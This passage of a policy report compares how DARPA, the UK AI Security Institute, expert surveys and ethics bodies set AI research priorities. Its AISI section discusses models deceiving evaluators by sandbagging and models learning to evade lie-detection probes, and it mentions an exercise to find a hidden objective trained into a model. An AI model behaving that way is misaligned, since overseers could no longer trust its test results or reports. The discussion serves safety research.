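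DARPA settled the remaining details by seeking agreement. In January 2026 it held a workshop for the new programme, AI Forge, with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to DARPA's report *AI Forge*, the participants agreed on the most important problems. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan, and they helped to decide what the sentence meant.

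On 1 June, DARPA announced in *AI Forge* (2026) that it had chosen 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

To illustrate the interpretability challenges, suppose the armed forces use an AI agent to manage supplies, and after three weeks it sends fuel to the wrong base.

- **Causes inside the model.** Many current methods show only that some internal feature and a decision went together. DARPA wants to know which mechanism caused the fuel order, in a form that investigators can test, and how that mechanism would behave under stress.
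- **Failures seen from outside.** An agency that rents a company's model may be unable to look inside it. The fault may go back to a message that the agent misread two weeks earlier. Investigators would need reliable records of what the agent did, and a way to isolate the step that went wrong, before they could hold anyone responsible.
- **Automation.** An expert might spend a month on that one order, and the agency may have thousands to check. DARPA wants systems that write explanations automatically for different readers, and that can cover images, audio and sensor data as well as text. It also wants continuous checks on them, because people may trust a fluent explanation that is false.
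- **Whole agents.** Here researchers would reconstruct how the agent set its goals, made plans, used tools and updated its memory over the three weeks. Explaining why the underlying model produced one word would not be enough.
- **Scientific discovery.** This has little to do with the fuel. DARPA asks how anyone can check research done by an AI system that knows more than the human experts, especially when no answer key exists.

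DARPA uses the term "interpretability" much more broadly than AISI does. It includes explanations written for users, which DARPA was already funding in 2017, and methods that don't involve examining the model's internals. The challenge on scientific discovery uses the term most broadly, since someone could confirm a proof is correct without learning anything about how the model found it.

DARPA justifies AI Forge by saying that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. It still asked the same companies to help choose the problems. They know better than anyone what they are leaving undone, and DARPA hopes they will eventually invest in it. They also have a stake in how others check their products, and DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, invites them to "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". A company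 might well prefer methods that work from outside the model, for example, because it could then keep its weights private. But agencies have their own reasons to want such methods, so finding these methods on the list does not show that companies pushed for them.

DARPA does not mention any universities or civil society groups among those it convened. It invited academics to propose answers in June, after the others had agreed on the questions. Involving academics so late probably harmed the technical quality of the list less than it might appear, because NSF, which helped guide the work, knows university research well. The absence of civil society groups is harder to make up for. All five challenges are written from the point of view of people who operate, oversee or study AI systems. None covers what someone harmed by a system's decision would need to know to contest it.

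DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, and the first revision seems to have improved it. By late August 2026, the website of the AI Forge forum, which GovSignals runs, showed a list for the programme's second cycle. The list had a new heading, "AI Assurance", which included a question about verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise. That question is very close to the awkward fifth challenge.

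Frequent revision has a drawback for applicants. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), the programme manager's letter to universities, described projects of $750,000 to $3m or more that would last up to a year. The list could therefore change once or twice during a project. A team that failed to win funding could apply again later, but only if its idea matched a challenge on the new list.

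The public record shows no research results so far. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, and its *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first cycle as closed. In late October, fifteen months after the Action Plan, DARPA's programme page mentioned no awards. Selection may have been under way, since "closed" may mean only that the application deadline had passed.

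Interpretability may get less than a third of the money, even when it arrives. In the first cycle, each university could submit one abstract on one of the 15 challenges, with a maximum budget of $1.5m. If all 129 institutions had applied and spread themselves evenly, each challenge would have received fewer than nine abstracts. But they had no reason to do so, and the list of challenges does not reserve a share for any subject.

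AI Forge is fairly typical of the plan it came from. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) looked for public evidence on all 103 of the plan's recommendations. It found that by 27 August the administration had completed a public administrative output for seven, partly implemented 54, and was still working on nine. The other 33 could not be verified from public sources. The record was strongest where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. DARPA has issued a good document for AI Forge, but nobody can tell whether agreement among users and companies produced good questions until there are projects.

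### AISI and the safety argument

Deception by a powerful model ranks highly on the factors AISI uses to choose its work, such as severity and the need for a government-backed body. It could also undermine AISI's testing, since a model can hide a dangerous ability by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

AISI is investigating whether probes could detect sandbagging more cheaply or reliably than other methods, and considers it essential to compare them with methods that look only at a model's behaviour. This is a useful rule for any funder of interpretability, because looking inside a model is worth paying for only if it reveals something that studying its behaviour would miss, or reveals the same thing at lower cost.

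AISI uses severity and the other factors to help choose a risk. To decide which experiments to fund, it uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Nobody can write a complete one for a very advanced AI system, so AISI's alignment team writes sketches that set out the claims such an argument would need and leave gaps where evidence is missing. The team then tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem and pay suitable researchers to work on it, including people in other fields who have never worked on AI alignment.

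In May 2025 AISI explained how this had worked for debate, a way of training AI systems through a game in which honest and accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer relying on debate would have to defend four claims:

1. The systems have learned to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if they play it well.
3. The systems will behave in much the same way after release.
4. Answers that are correct most of the time are safe enough.

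Interpretability is one way to support the claim about behaviour after release. A model might behave well during training but badly in situations that training never covered. AISI asks whether researchers could use information inside the model to construct such situations, a problem it calls "eliciting bad contexts". Developers could then include these situations in training. A researcher could solve this problem without understanding the whole network, and others could meanwhile work on debate as if it had been solved.

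The claim that the systems have learned to play well has another gap. A model could avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. AISI thinks ruling this out will probably require some understanding of the model's internals. It notes that many researchers would turn to mechanistic interpretability, which means working out the computations inside a network, but it is unsure whether this will scale to advanced models. It names learning theory, the mathematical study of what training can achieve, as an alternative.

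Interpretability researchers have to compete with mathematicians for AISI funding to fill the same gap in the support for a claim. This seems better than giving interpretability its own budget and hoping for useful results. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because a method that produces attractive visualisations of a network has still failed if it doesn't support the claim.

The value of these questions depends on the plan behind them, and that plan, debate, may not work. In some debates a dishonest player can quickly make an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent an impractically long time to find. AISI acknowledges that, according to current theory, debate will therefore not reliably produce honest systems.

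A reader who commented on AISI's post did not expect debate to succeed either, but thought many of the problems would be useful anyway. The reader added that researchers who started from a different training method would frame the problems differently. AISI agreed it was important that some of the results not depend on debate. Eliciting bad contexts meets that condition, because any training method will leave some situations out, but some of the mathematical questions about the rules of debate do not. A cautious funder could write sketches for two or three rival plans and start with the gaps that appear in all of them.

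### Lie detection

AISI's alignment team chose honesty as the first property to argue for. It reasoned that many ways of causing large-scale harm involve deception, that people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action was dangerous, and that honesty is easier to define, and sometimes easier to verify, than other goals. The Alignment Project's interpretability list accordingly begins with lie detection.

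Researchers might build a simple lie detector by instructing a model to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely. They then train a probe to tell the two sets of answers apart and test it on lies it has not seen. Existing probes do this fairly well in some experiments. AISI is more interested in what would make probes fail on a future system.

It lists four established subproblems. Two are familiar difficulties with probes: separating what a model believes from what it thinks the user believes, and applying detectors to more capable models. Another is training a model against its lie detector. If training penalises the model whenever the detector fires, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Developers could train against the detector by accident if information from it leaked into training.

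The remaining subproblem is whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that even a highly capable system would have to use to deceive anyone. If there are, a detector aimed at them should keep working however sophisticated the system becomes. Experiments on current models can make the existence of such mechanisms more or less plausible but cannot settle the question, because it concerns systems that nobody has built.

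AISI then lists three questions on which it knows of no prior work. The first is whether researchers could combine probes with interrogation, since an interrogator can direct a model's attention to a particular statement and a probe may still work when the model's answers are convincing. The second is whether more sophisticated deception is easier to detect, for instance because training a model to keep secrets leaves clearer traces inside it. The third is whether several detectors together do better than a single probe. A small team with an open model could probably make progress on this third question within months.

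The interpretability list has 19 subproblems under four headings. AISI marks ten as established and seven as new, and leaves the two on eliciting bad contexts unsorted. The labels help applicants see whether to start with the existing literature or expect to find very little. They are weaker evidence about which questions deserve money, because a lack of prior work may mean that everyone has overlooked a good idea, or that several people tried it and never published their failures.

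### Scoring by experts

DARPA and AISI both relied on a fairly small group to decide what mattered. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, sought judgments from many more people. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10m of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to get a "promise"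 score out of 25.

For example, eight people rated the importance of "validating and applying interpretability methods", with an average of 4.38, and seven rated its tractability, with an average of 4.00. Multiplying the averages gives 17.5, which ranked the area 13th of the 76 with enough ratings.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.5 |
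| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 |
| 27 | Changing pretraining to make models more interpretable | 4.00 | 3.80 | 15.2 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| 40 | Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 |
| 50 | Developmental interpretability (how a model's internals change in training) | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 |
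| 55 | Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |

Experts clearly favoured testing and using interpretability methods over analysing features and circuits, the parts researchers hope to use to explain a network. They ranked evaluations of dangerous capabilities above both, giving them most of the top ten places.

The exact ranks mean much less. Eight people rated the importance of validating interpretability methods. If one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to 16.5 and its rank from 13th to 18th. Understanding how language models reason ranked 12th, but only three people rated its importance. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

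Multiplying the averages also hides the trade-off between importance and tractability, which a funder ought to weigh deliberately. The top two areas in the table have the same score, but experts gave one the maximum rating for importance and a moderate rating for tractability, and rated the other slightly less important but more tractable. A funder with $10m and two years should probably prefer the more tractable area, while a national institute with a five-year core grant could reasonably choose the harder one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this harder kind of work may need larger programmes lasting several years.

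The survey's definition of importance excluded a good deal. For example, a method that exposed discrimination in one bank's lending would score badly unless the harm reached billions of dollars. The researchers mainly approached people who had written leading papers in the areas on the list, which ensured expertise but meant that many were in effect rating their own field. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science, and only one mainly worked for a government.

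All 20 areas under ethics, fairness, accountability and privacy are missing from the published ranking because they received too few ratings. The survey therefore provides no evidence that experts think poorly of these areas, though someone who looked only at the ranking could easily get that impression.

O'Brien and colleagues separately report how much experts disagreed, which may be the most useful result for a funder. Experts largely agreed about validating interpretability methods, where the average variance of their ratings was 0.44. For feature and circuit analysis it was 2.56, the second highest in the survey. Some experts must have rated that area very highly and others near the bottom of the scale, so the average of about 3 reflects very few experts' opinions.

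### One proposal under three procedures

Consider a university team that wants $1m to test whether a lie detector built with small open models still works on larger ones.

AI Forge would be difficult to apply to. The team could present the project under DARPA's challenge on causes inside the model, but it would need to produce results within a year and show how they could help someone operating a system in a critical setting. The university would also have to choose this project over all its researchers' other ideas for AI Forge that cycle. For AISI, the project matches an established subproblem almost word for word, so the team would mainly have to defend its methods.

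A funder using the experts' scores would first have to classify the project. It might count as validating interpretability methods, which came 13th, or as eliciting latent knowledge, which came 39th. If the detector relied on features inside the model, it could also count as feature and circuit analysis, which came 60th. The scores can help a funder decide how to divide a large budget, but they are too coarse for choosing between proposals.

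Choosing questions by agreement among users makes most sense when those users will adopt the results, as DARPA expects defence agencies to do. It is a poor way to find risks that users have not noticed or that companies would rather not discuss. Working from a safety argument is better at finding such risks, provided the argument's plan is sound. Expert scores could be an easy check on either method, particularly when experts disagree about a topic high on a funder's list.

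DARPA, AISI and the surveyed experts all favoured interpretability research that someone could use or test over understanding for its own sake. That agreement should worry funders a little, because researchers developed many of today's practical methods from basic work on how networks represent information, and each of these procedures for setting priorities would rank such work low unless it came with an application. Funders who adopt these procedures should reserve some money for investigator-led research.

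### When to drop a line of work

DARPA's Explainable AI programme had an end date, so DARPA never had to decide whether to drop it. Most funders do have to make that decision, often while the researchers they support still believe in the work. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, faced it in 2025 with sparse autoencoders.

A single number among a model's activations often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network designed to separate them. Researchers train it to represent each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and then to rebuild the list from those features. When this works, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a place, a grammatical pattern or a mistake in computer code.

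DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In July 2024 it released more than 400 of them for Google's open Gemma 2 models for other researchers to use. In March 2025 it announced that it would give research on them lower priority. The team had tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests, including kinds missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe did better, and retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

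The team still thought sparse autoencoders could help researchers explore an unfamiliar model, but it concluded that they had not brought the advance it had hoped for and that its time would be better spent on other work.

Other researchers replied that DeepMind had tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued later in 2025 that these tools work well for discovering unknown concepts but poorly for acting on known ones. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they must already know what they are looking for. DeepMind's team had plenty of examples of harmful requests. Researchers who suspect that a model has developed an unusual behaviour can't train a probe to find it if they don't know what the behaviour is.

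Anthropic had also invested heavily in the method and continued to pursue it. Earlier that March it had published an exercise in which four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that it had deliberately trained into a model. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. But the successful teams could also search the model's training data, so the exercise showed that sparse autoencoders could help but not that they were necessary.

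O'Brien and colleagues finished collecting answers three weeks before DeepMind's announcement, and their respondents were already divided over feature and circuit analysis, the area closest to this work. AISI has kept sparse autoencoders on its problem list, but mostly raises doubts about them. It asks whether researchers could get similar benefits for a fraction of the cost, and whether features would still make sense in a system whose concepts are alien to people. Researchers might study the second question in chess programs that play better than any human. AISI also asks what happens if future models do more of their reasoning without words, since researchers mostly identify a feature by looking at the words that activate it.

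A feature that seems to mark every example of something may also have "holes", because the pressure to use as few features as possible can lead the autoencoder to represent some examples in another way. This matters for safety because an engineer who used the feature as an alarm would not know which cases it missed.

DeepMind's decision is a good model in some respects. The team compared its favoured tool with an alternative that required fewer resources on a task that mattered, published a result that reflected badly on its own earlier work, and limited its conclusion to its own priorities. Public funders should be slower to copy that conclusion. A company team can change direction within weeks, but an institute that has recruited doctoral students cannot. An institute that followed every change of direction at the leading laboratories would always be a year or two behind them and would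 add very little to the companies' work.

The strong disagreement among experts about sparse autoencoders is a reason to pay for a decisive test before cutting the work or committing to a large programme. Researchers could hide several unusual behaviours in an open model and ask teams to find them without access to the training data. Some teams would have sparse autoencoders and others only simpler tools, with the same time and computing budget for all. A public laboratory is well placed to run this test because, unlike DeepMind or Anthropic, it has no past investment that gives it a stake in the result. It should decide beforehand how much better the teams with autoencoders would need to perform for funding to continue.

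## Choosing ethics questions and placing ethics researchers

An institute cannot test by experiment whether it has picked the right ethical questions, as researchers can test whether a lie detector works. The people with most at stake, such as applicants refused a loan, are seldom present when it picks them. The institute therefore has to decide who may propose its ethical questions. It also has to decide where its ethics researchers work, because a philosopher in a separate institute and one on an engineering team hear about different problems and have different chances of changing anything.

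### Project ExplAIn and the citizens' juries

In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review of how to grow the British AI industry. They recommended that the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, develop a framework for explaining "processes, services and decisions delivered by AI". The government took up the idea in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018 and asked the two bodies for guidance on explaining AI decisions, according to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019).

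Hall and Pesenti had listed work on explaining AI decisions among their measures to support the uptake of AI, and that aim shaped the question. The Turing and the ICO were to work out how an organisation should explain a decision it had made with AI. The commission did not cover whether the organisation should have used AI for that decision.

At the Turing, the public policy programme took on the work. Its researchers and the ICO wanted to know what people expected from an explanation. They thought a survey would be too shallow for such a complicated subject, so the ICO chose citizens' juries. In a citizens' jury, a small group selected to resemble the population hears expert witnesses, discusses a policy question for several days and votes.

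The ICO and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester jointly commissioned two juries. In February 2019, 18 people met in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry, for five days each. The organisers picked them from 451 applicants to match England's population on age, gender, ethnicity and education, and a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that each juror received £500.

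The jurors spent two days with witnesses, including a data protection lawyer, a researcher who argued for accuracy and another who argued for explanations. Then, for each of four decisions, they had to choose between three imaginary systems. System A was 75% accurate, and anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was 85% accurate and could show which factors mattered but not how. System C, a deep learning system, was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

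| Decision | Votes for A (75%, full explanation) | Votes for B (85%, partial explanation) | Votes for C (95%, no explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to transplant patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors wanted the right answer quickly. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, since a winner doesn't care how the numbers were drawn. Jurors wanted reasons for job applicants and offenders because those people could use them to do better next time or to challenge the decision. They also worried more about bias in those cases, where the data reflected human judgments. No juror thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every context.

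Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a blanket right to an explanation might not match what citizens want. The votes seem to me weaker support for this than they look, because they depended so much on the accuracy figures. Among 1,000 possible stroke patients, system A would get 250 wrong and system C only 50, so getting an explanation meant accepting 200 more wrong diagnoses. The organisers had chosen these figures to make the choice clear. The jurors might well have voted differently if the gap had been two percentage points instead of twenty. Some experts also think the trade-off is false, since engineers can often explain accurate systems with more effort.

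There were other problems with comparing the settings. The witnesses on the medical cases were a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. Those on the other two were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, and the jurors heard from nobody a system had turned down for a job. The ICO also conceded that its questions may have encouraged jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who get a correct decision. The two juries disagreed on recruitment, with Manchester split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry choosing B. The large majorities on health are hard to dismiss, but with only 36 jurors, the closer votes don't settle much.

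The jurors had no say in the question either. On the last day, the organisers asked them what else would build confidence in AI decisions. Six of the ten ideas they ranked highest concerned public education and awareness, which guidance for organisations could do little to address.

Companies could influence the text of the planned guidance, whereas the public had been consulted on a principle. In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing held three roundtables for data scientists, senior executives and compliance staff, and 43 of the 57 places went to the private sector. Some executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost. Participants also saw an outline and said what was missing, but nobody had asked the jurors what an explanation should contain or when people should get it. A public consultation on the full draft, open until 24 January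 2020, reduced the imbalance somewhat, though National Technology News' *ICO Alan Turing Institute AI Guidance Consultation* describes a document aimed at data scientists, developers and business owners.

### What happened to the guidance

The ICO and the Turing published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020. They asked organisations to be transparent and accountable, consider the context and reflect on a system's effects. They described six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. A bank could include some of these in a letter refusing a loan and give others, such as details of its accuracy tests, to customers who ask.

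The juries' influence is clearest in how the draft guidance treats context. According to Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Draft Guidance On Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, organisations were to consider the domain, impact, data, urgency and audience before choosing how to explain an AI decision. A hospital treating a stroke and an employer rejecting an applicant could therefore give different explanations, much as the jurors had wanted.

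The guidance has never been binding, and ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* calls it good practice rather than a statutory code. In the guidance's first year, the ICO consulted 56 organisations that used AI to make decisions about customers. Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, reports that they found the guidance useful but long, and that some felt parts of it suited large organisations better than small ones. The ICO added a summary and promised case studies. It also took the replies as a sign that the guidance was having "a material impact" on those organisations. This is encouraging, but the ICO had not consulted the people who receive the explanations.

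In June 2025 the Data (Use and Access) Act changed the rules on automated decisions, and the ICO put the guidance under review. According to Pinsent Masons, the ICO had already promised a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, covering "transparency and explainability", and expected to publish it within a year. The code is late, and the regulations requiring the Information Commissioner to write it came into force only on 12 May 2026. Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027 (*The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). Courts will then have to take it into account in relevant cases.

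The ICO also consulted on new guidance about automated decisions between March and May 2026. Inside Privacy notes that, in the draft, the ICO tells organisations to avoid overly technical accounts of how algorithms work. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's AI guidance as forthcoming, so the 2020 guidance remains in use. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the ICO listed the 2020 guidance among four existing documents on which it was building its approach to AI agents. If the code covers explanations as promised, the question Hall and Pesenti identified in 2017 will have taken about ten years to gain legal weight.

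### TRAILS and participatory research

The US Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) tries to involve affected people for longer and in more of the work. NSF selected it in a competition for AI institutes, and it began in May 2023 with $20m from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members are the University of Maryland, George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University.

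TRAILS relies on participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or live with its effects help design it. According to the award description, reproduced in HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, the institute plans to draw out the concerns of groups ranging from schools to congressional staff. Other researchers in the institute build more transparent algorithms, measure whether people find AI systems understandable, and study how governments regulate them. The award also provides for ethnographers to study TRAILS itself by observing its members at work, and to document how technical choices affect governance. Other institutes could do the same to find out whether their ethicists have influence.

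The award description says that TRAILS will work with "historically marginalized and minoritized groups", language that became risky when NSF began terminating grants on diversity in April 2025. TRAILS kept its award. By September 2025 NSF had committed $17.2m to it, and it was due to run until May 2028.

TRAILS spends part of its money on seed grants, which fund new teams to get the first results they need to apply for larger grants elsewhere. GW Today's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024) describes the first round as a way to bring more diverse stakeholders into AI development. UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024), TRAILS (2025) and Ventsias (2026) give the amounts for later rounds.

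| Announced | Grants | Total | Average grant | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | Just over $1.5m | About $188,000 | Chatbots to help people stop smoking; robots to assist carers of autistic children |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 | AI-generated health information; safety of autonomous vehicles |
| July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 | About $107,000 | AI education for families; AI in disaster recovery |
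| August 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 | About $103,000 | AI policy in local government; safer drones |

The four rounds total about $3.45m for 25 projects, roughly a sixth of the original award, and the average grant has fallen by almost half. In March 2026 TRAILS added 11 awards of up to $25,000 each for projects that help communities engage with AI, according to GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026).

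Affected people have more influence in some of these projects than in others. In one of the 2026 projects, students will help lecturers and health professionals design a four-course certificate in the responsible use of AI in public health. In a 2025 project, researchers asked young people, parents and teachers what "AI literacy" meant to them and what they would need to learn it. In other projects, people mostly supply data and don't shape the research. For example, one team analyses the words that survey respondents use about trust in AI. The drone team tests its systems in simulations. These projects may still be good research.

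TRAILS chose the 2025 projects for their potential to advance its four areas of research and awarded the grants to people at its four universities. Participants can therefore influence how a project is done more easily than which projects are funded. British health research gives participants more say over the questions. Since 2004, the James Lind Alliance has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition, which funders can then take up. An AI institute could do the same with people refused loans or benefits before writing a call for proposals.

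TRAILS also resembles Project ExplAIn in its concern with AI adoption. According to its award description, untrustworthy AI "will result in slower adoption", and its director, Hal Daumé III, argued in 2025 that people who don't trust AI won't want to use it. Hall and Pesenti had likewise wanted explanations because they would help AI spread. This argument appeals to funders and has led them to support useful work. But it presents reluctance as a problem to solve, and some of the people taking part may have good reasons for not wanting the system at all.

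### Four arrangements for ethics researchers

Some ethics researchers work in separate institutes. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society. Its researchers can criticise an AI laboratory whose managers do not control their budget. However, they have to persuade outsiders to show them systems, and often see a system only when it is already in use. When a separate institute exists, staff at technical institutes can also come to think that ethics is not their job. TRAILS is the closest equivalent in NSF's network, although it also employs engineers.

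The Turing instead put its ethicists inside a technical institute. For Project ExplAIn, the public policy programme could draw on data scientists as well as specialists in ethics and policy, and David Leslie, the Turing's ethics fellow, chaired the data scientists' roundtable. A separate institute would have found it harder to write technical guidance that engineers took seriously. But the programme depended on managers with other priorities, and by 2025 it faced possible closure.

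When the Japanese research organisation RIKEN founded its Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) in 2016, it set up a group on AI in society beside two technical groups, one for general methods and one for applications. This gave ethics its own place in the centre's structure, which it did not have in the Alan Turing Institute's 2023 strategy. The society group also included researchers who developed technical methods for privacy and for giving people control over their data. This helped ethicists and engineers meet, but the group's size therefore overstates how much ethics research RIKEN was doing.

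In the Netherlands, ethicists join projects about particular uses of AI, called ELSA Labs after the ethical, legal and societal aspects of technology. In 2022 the Dutch Research Council funded five, on subjects including defence, public safety, and poverty and debt. Each lab brings researchers together with companies, public bodies and civil society groups. Before anyone has built a model, an ethicist in a lab on debt can ask whether a council should use unpaid bills to identify struggling households. She also learns details of debt counselling that no general guideline would contain. However, the partners who supply the data and the problem may come to decide which criticisms are practical. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the grant.

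The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the complete human genetic code, is the best-known case of reserving a fixed share of a research budget for ethics. James Watson, who led the US National Institutes of Health's part of the project, announced in 1988 that some of the money would go to studying its ethical, legal and social implications. The share began at about 3% and later rose to 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum for the institutes' genome research in 1993. At the Turing, 5% of a recent year's spending would have been about £2.9m.

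A fixed share protects ethics research from managers looking for savings, and it let a generation of scholars build careers on the ethics of genetics. But it did not guarantee influence, and critics complained that the programme paid for many studies with no reliable way to turn them into policy. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired its advisory working group, recalled in *The Clone Age* (1999) that Watson had said he wanted a group that would talk and get nothing done. Defenders point to the law passed in 2008, eighteen years after the programme began, that bars US health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds. Scholars in the programme had helped to make the case for it.

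I would start with an ethics group inside the national AI institute, give it its own director and a protected minimum budget, and lend its members to application projects. A separate institute is still worth having to publish criticism that insiders could not safely publish.

### How ethics researchers have fared

Much of the close research on these arrangements comes from nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where funders tried them before they were tried in AI. Ana Viseu spent three years as the in-house social scientist at a nanotechnology facility at Cornell University. In *Caring for nanotechnology?* (2015), she described how social scientists were expected to observe the technical work without disturbing it. Because they were responsible for "society", everyone else could carry on as before.

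Equal formal rank did not solve this. In 2006 NSF funded SynBERC, a centre for synthetic biology in which "human practices" was one of four main research areas, with the anthropologist Paul Rabinow in charge. Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wrote in *Designing Human Practices* (2012) that many of the biologists and engineers were indifferent to their work and suffered no consequences for ignoring it. An engineer eventually took over the area. RIKEN's structure looks similar, and formal rank alone would not have been enough for it to do better.

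Andrew Balmer, Jane Calvert and colleagues (2015) reflected on similar collaborations in British synthetic biology. Scientists often expected the social scientists to speak for the public or predict how people would react. Social scientists can do little of either with confidence, and this work took time away from their own research.

Erik Fisher had better results when he worked alongside researchers in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. He regularly asked them what they were deciding, what alternatives they had and who might be affected, and some of them changed their materials or procedures as a result. He later organised similar visits of about twelve weeks to about twenty laboratories. His method may work partly because it asks about choices researchers can make themselves that day, such as which of two catalysts to use, rather than whether the whole field should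 exist.

In AI, the closest evidence comes from companies. Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Launch dates took priority over their concerns, their results were hard to express in the metrics managers used to judge success, and reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Workers could also put their careers at risk by raising objections. National institutes launch fewer products, but the Turing's recent history suggests that they also reorganise often.

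Most of these accounts come from the ethics researchers, and engineers might describe the same events differently. Fisher, too, was assessing a method he had developed. Still, the complaints are similar across several fields and two countries, so personality clashes are unlikely to explain them all.

### Recurring failures and the replies to them

Ethicists often join projects too late. An outsider can check this by comparing the date an ethicist joined with the date the team chose its data and purpose. An ethicist who joins after those choices can improve the consent form or the wording of an explanation, but can't easily question the project's aim. At the ExplAIn roundtables, participants said new products were appearing so fast that legal and compliance departments had no chance to contribute. Defenders of later involvement argue that nobody can foresee a technology's effects before it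 exists. But as the philosopher David Collingridge famously argued in 1980, a technology is hard to change by the time its effects are clear. It therefore makes sense to involve ethicists at the start and keep paying them afterwards, which a grant can specify.

A second complaint is that ethics becomes a service to engineers. Ethicists who mostly review other people's applications, run public events and write the section on social impact are not doing much AI ethics research, even if the budget classes their work that way. Defenders say that engineers' questions are real questions and that answering them helps ethicists gain access and trust. Project ExplAIn supports this view, since it was commissioned and still produced guidance that has lasted for more than six years. Commissions become a problem when they take up all of an ethicist's time, so an institute could reserve a fixed part of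 that time, perhaps half, for questions that nobody else has asked.

Ethicists also rarely have the power to stop a project. University ethics committees can refuse permission, but they mainly protect the people who take part in a study, so they can approve a lending model that later harms thousands of borrowers. If nobody at an institute can name a recent project that changed because ethicists objected, the ethicists probably don't have much power. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a veto would make engineers hide their doubts, and that philosophers disagree too much to deserve one.

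Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI withholds grant money until researchers have satisfied a panel from several disciplines that they have described the risks their project poses to society and how they will address them. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues (2021) reported on the first year in *Ethics and society review*, when the panel considered 41 proposals. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports, and Stanford is a wealthy private university. But a national institute with a core grant already decides which projects to fund, so it could add this condition without asking a minister for new powers.

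## Turning priorities into calls and awards

Stanford's panel sets conditions for researchers at one university, while a national funder can set them for every university in the country by writing them into a call. Applicants read the call closely because the funder may return a proposal that doesn't fit, and they choose partners and experiments to match it long before reviewers see the proposal.

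NSF is the easiest funder to study, because it has published four calls for AI institutes and anyone can compare the wording.

### The four NSF calls

The first call was NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019). NSF reused the title for its 2020, 2021 and 2023 calls. Each time, teams applying for an institute had to choose one of the listed themes as their main focus.

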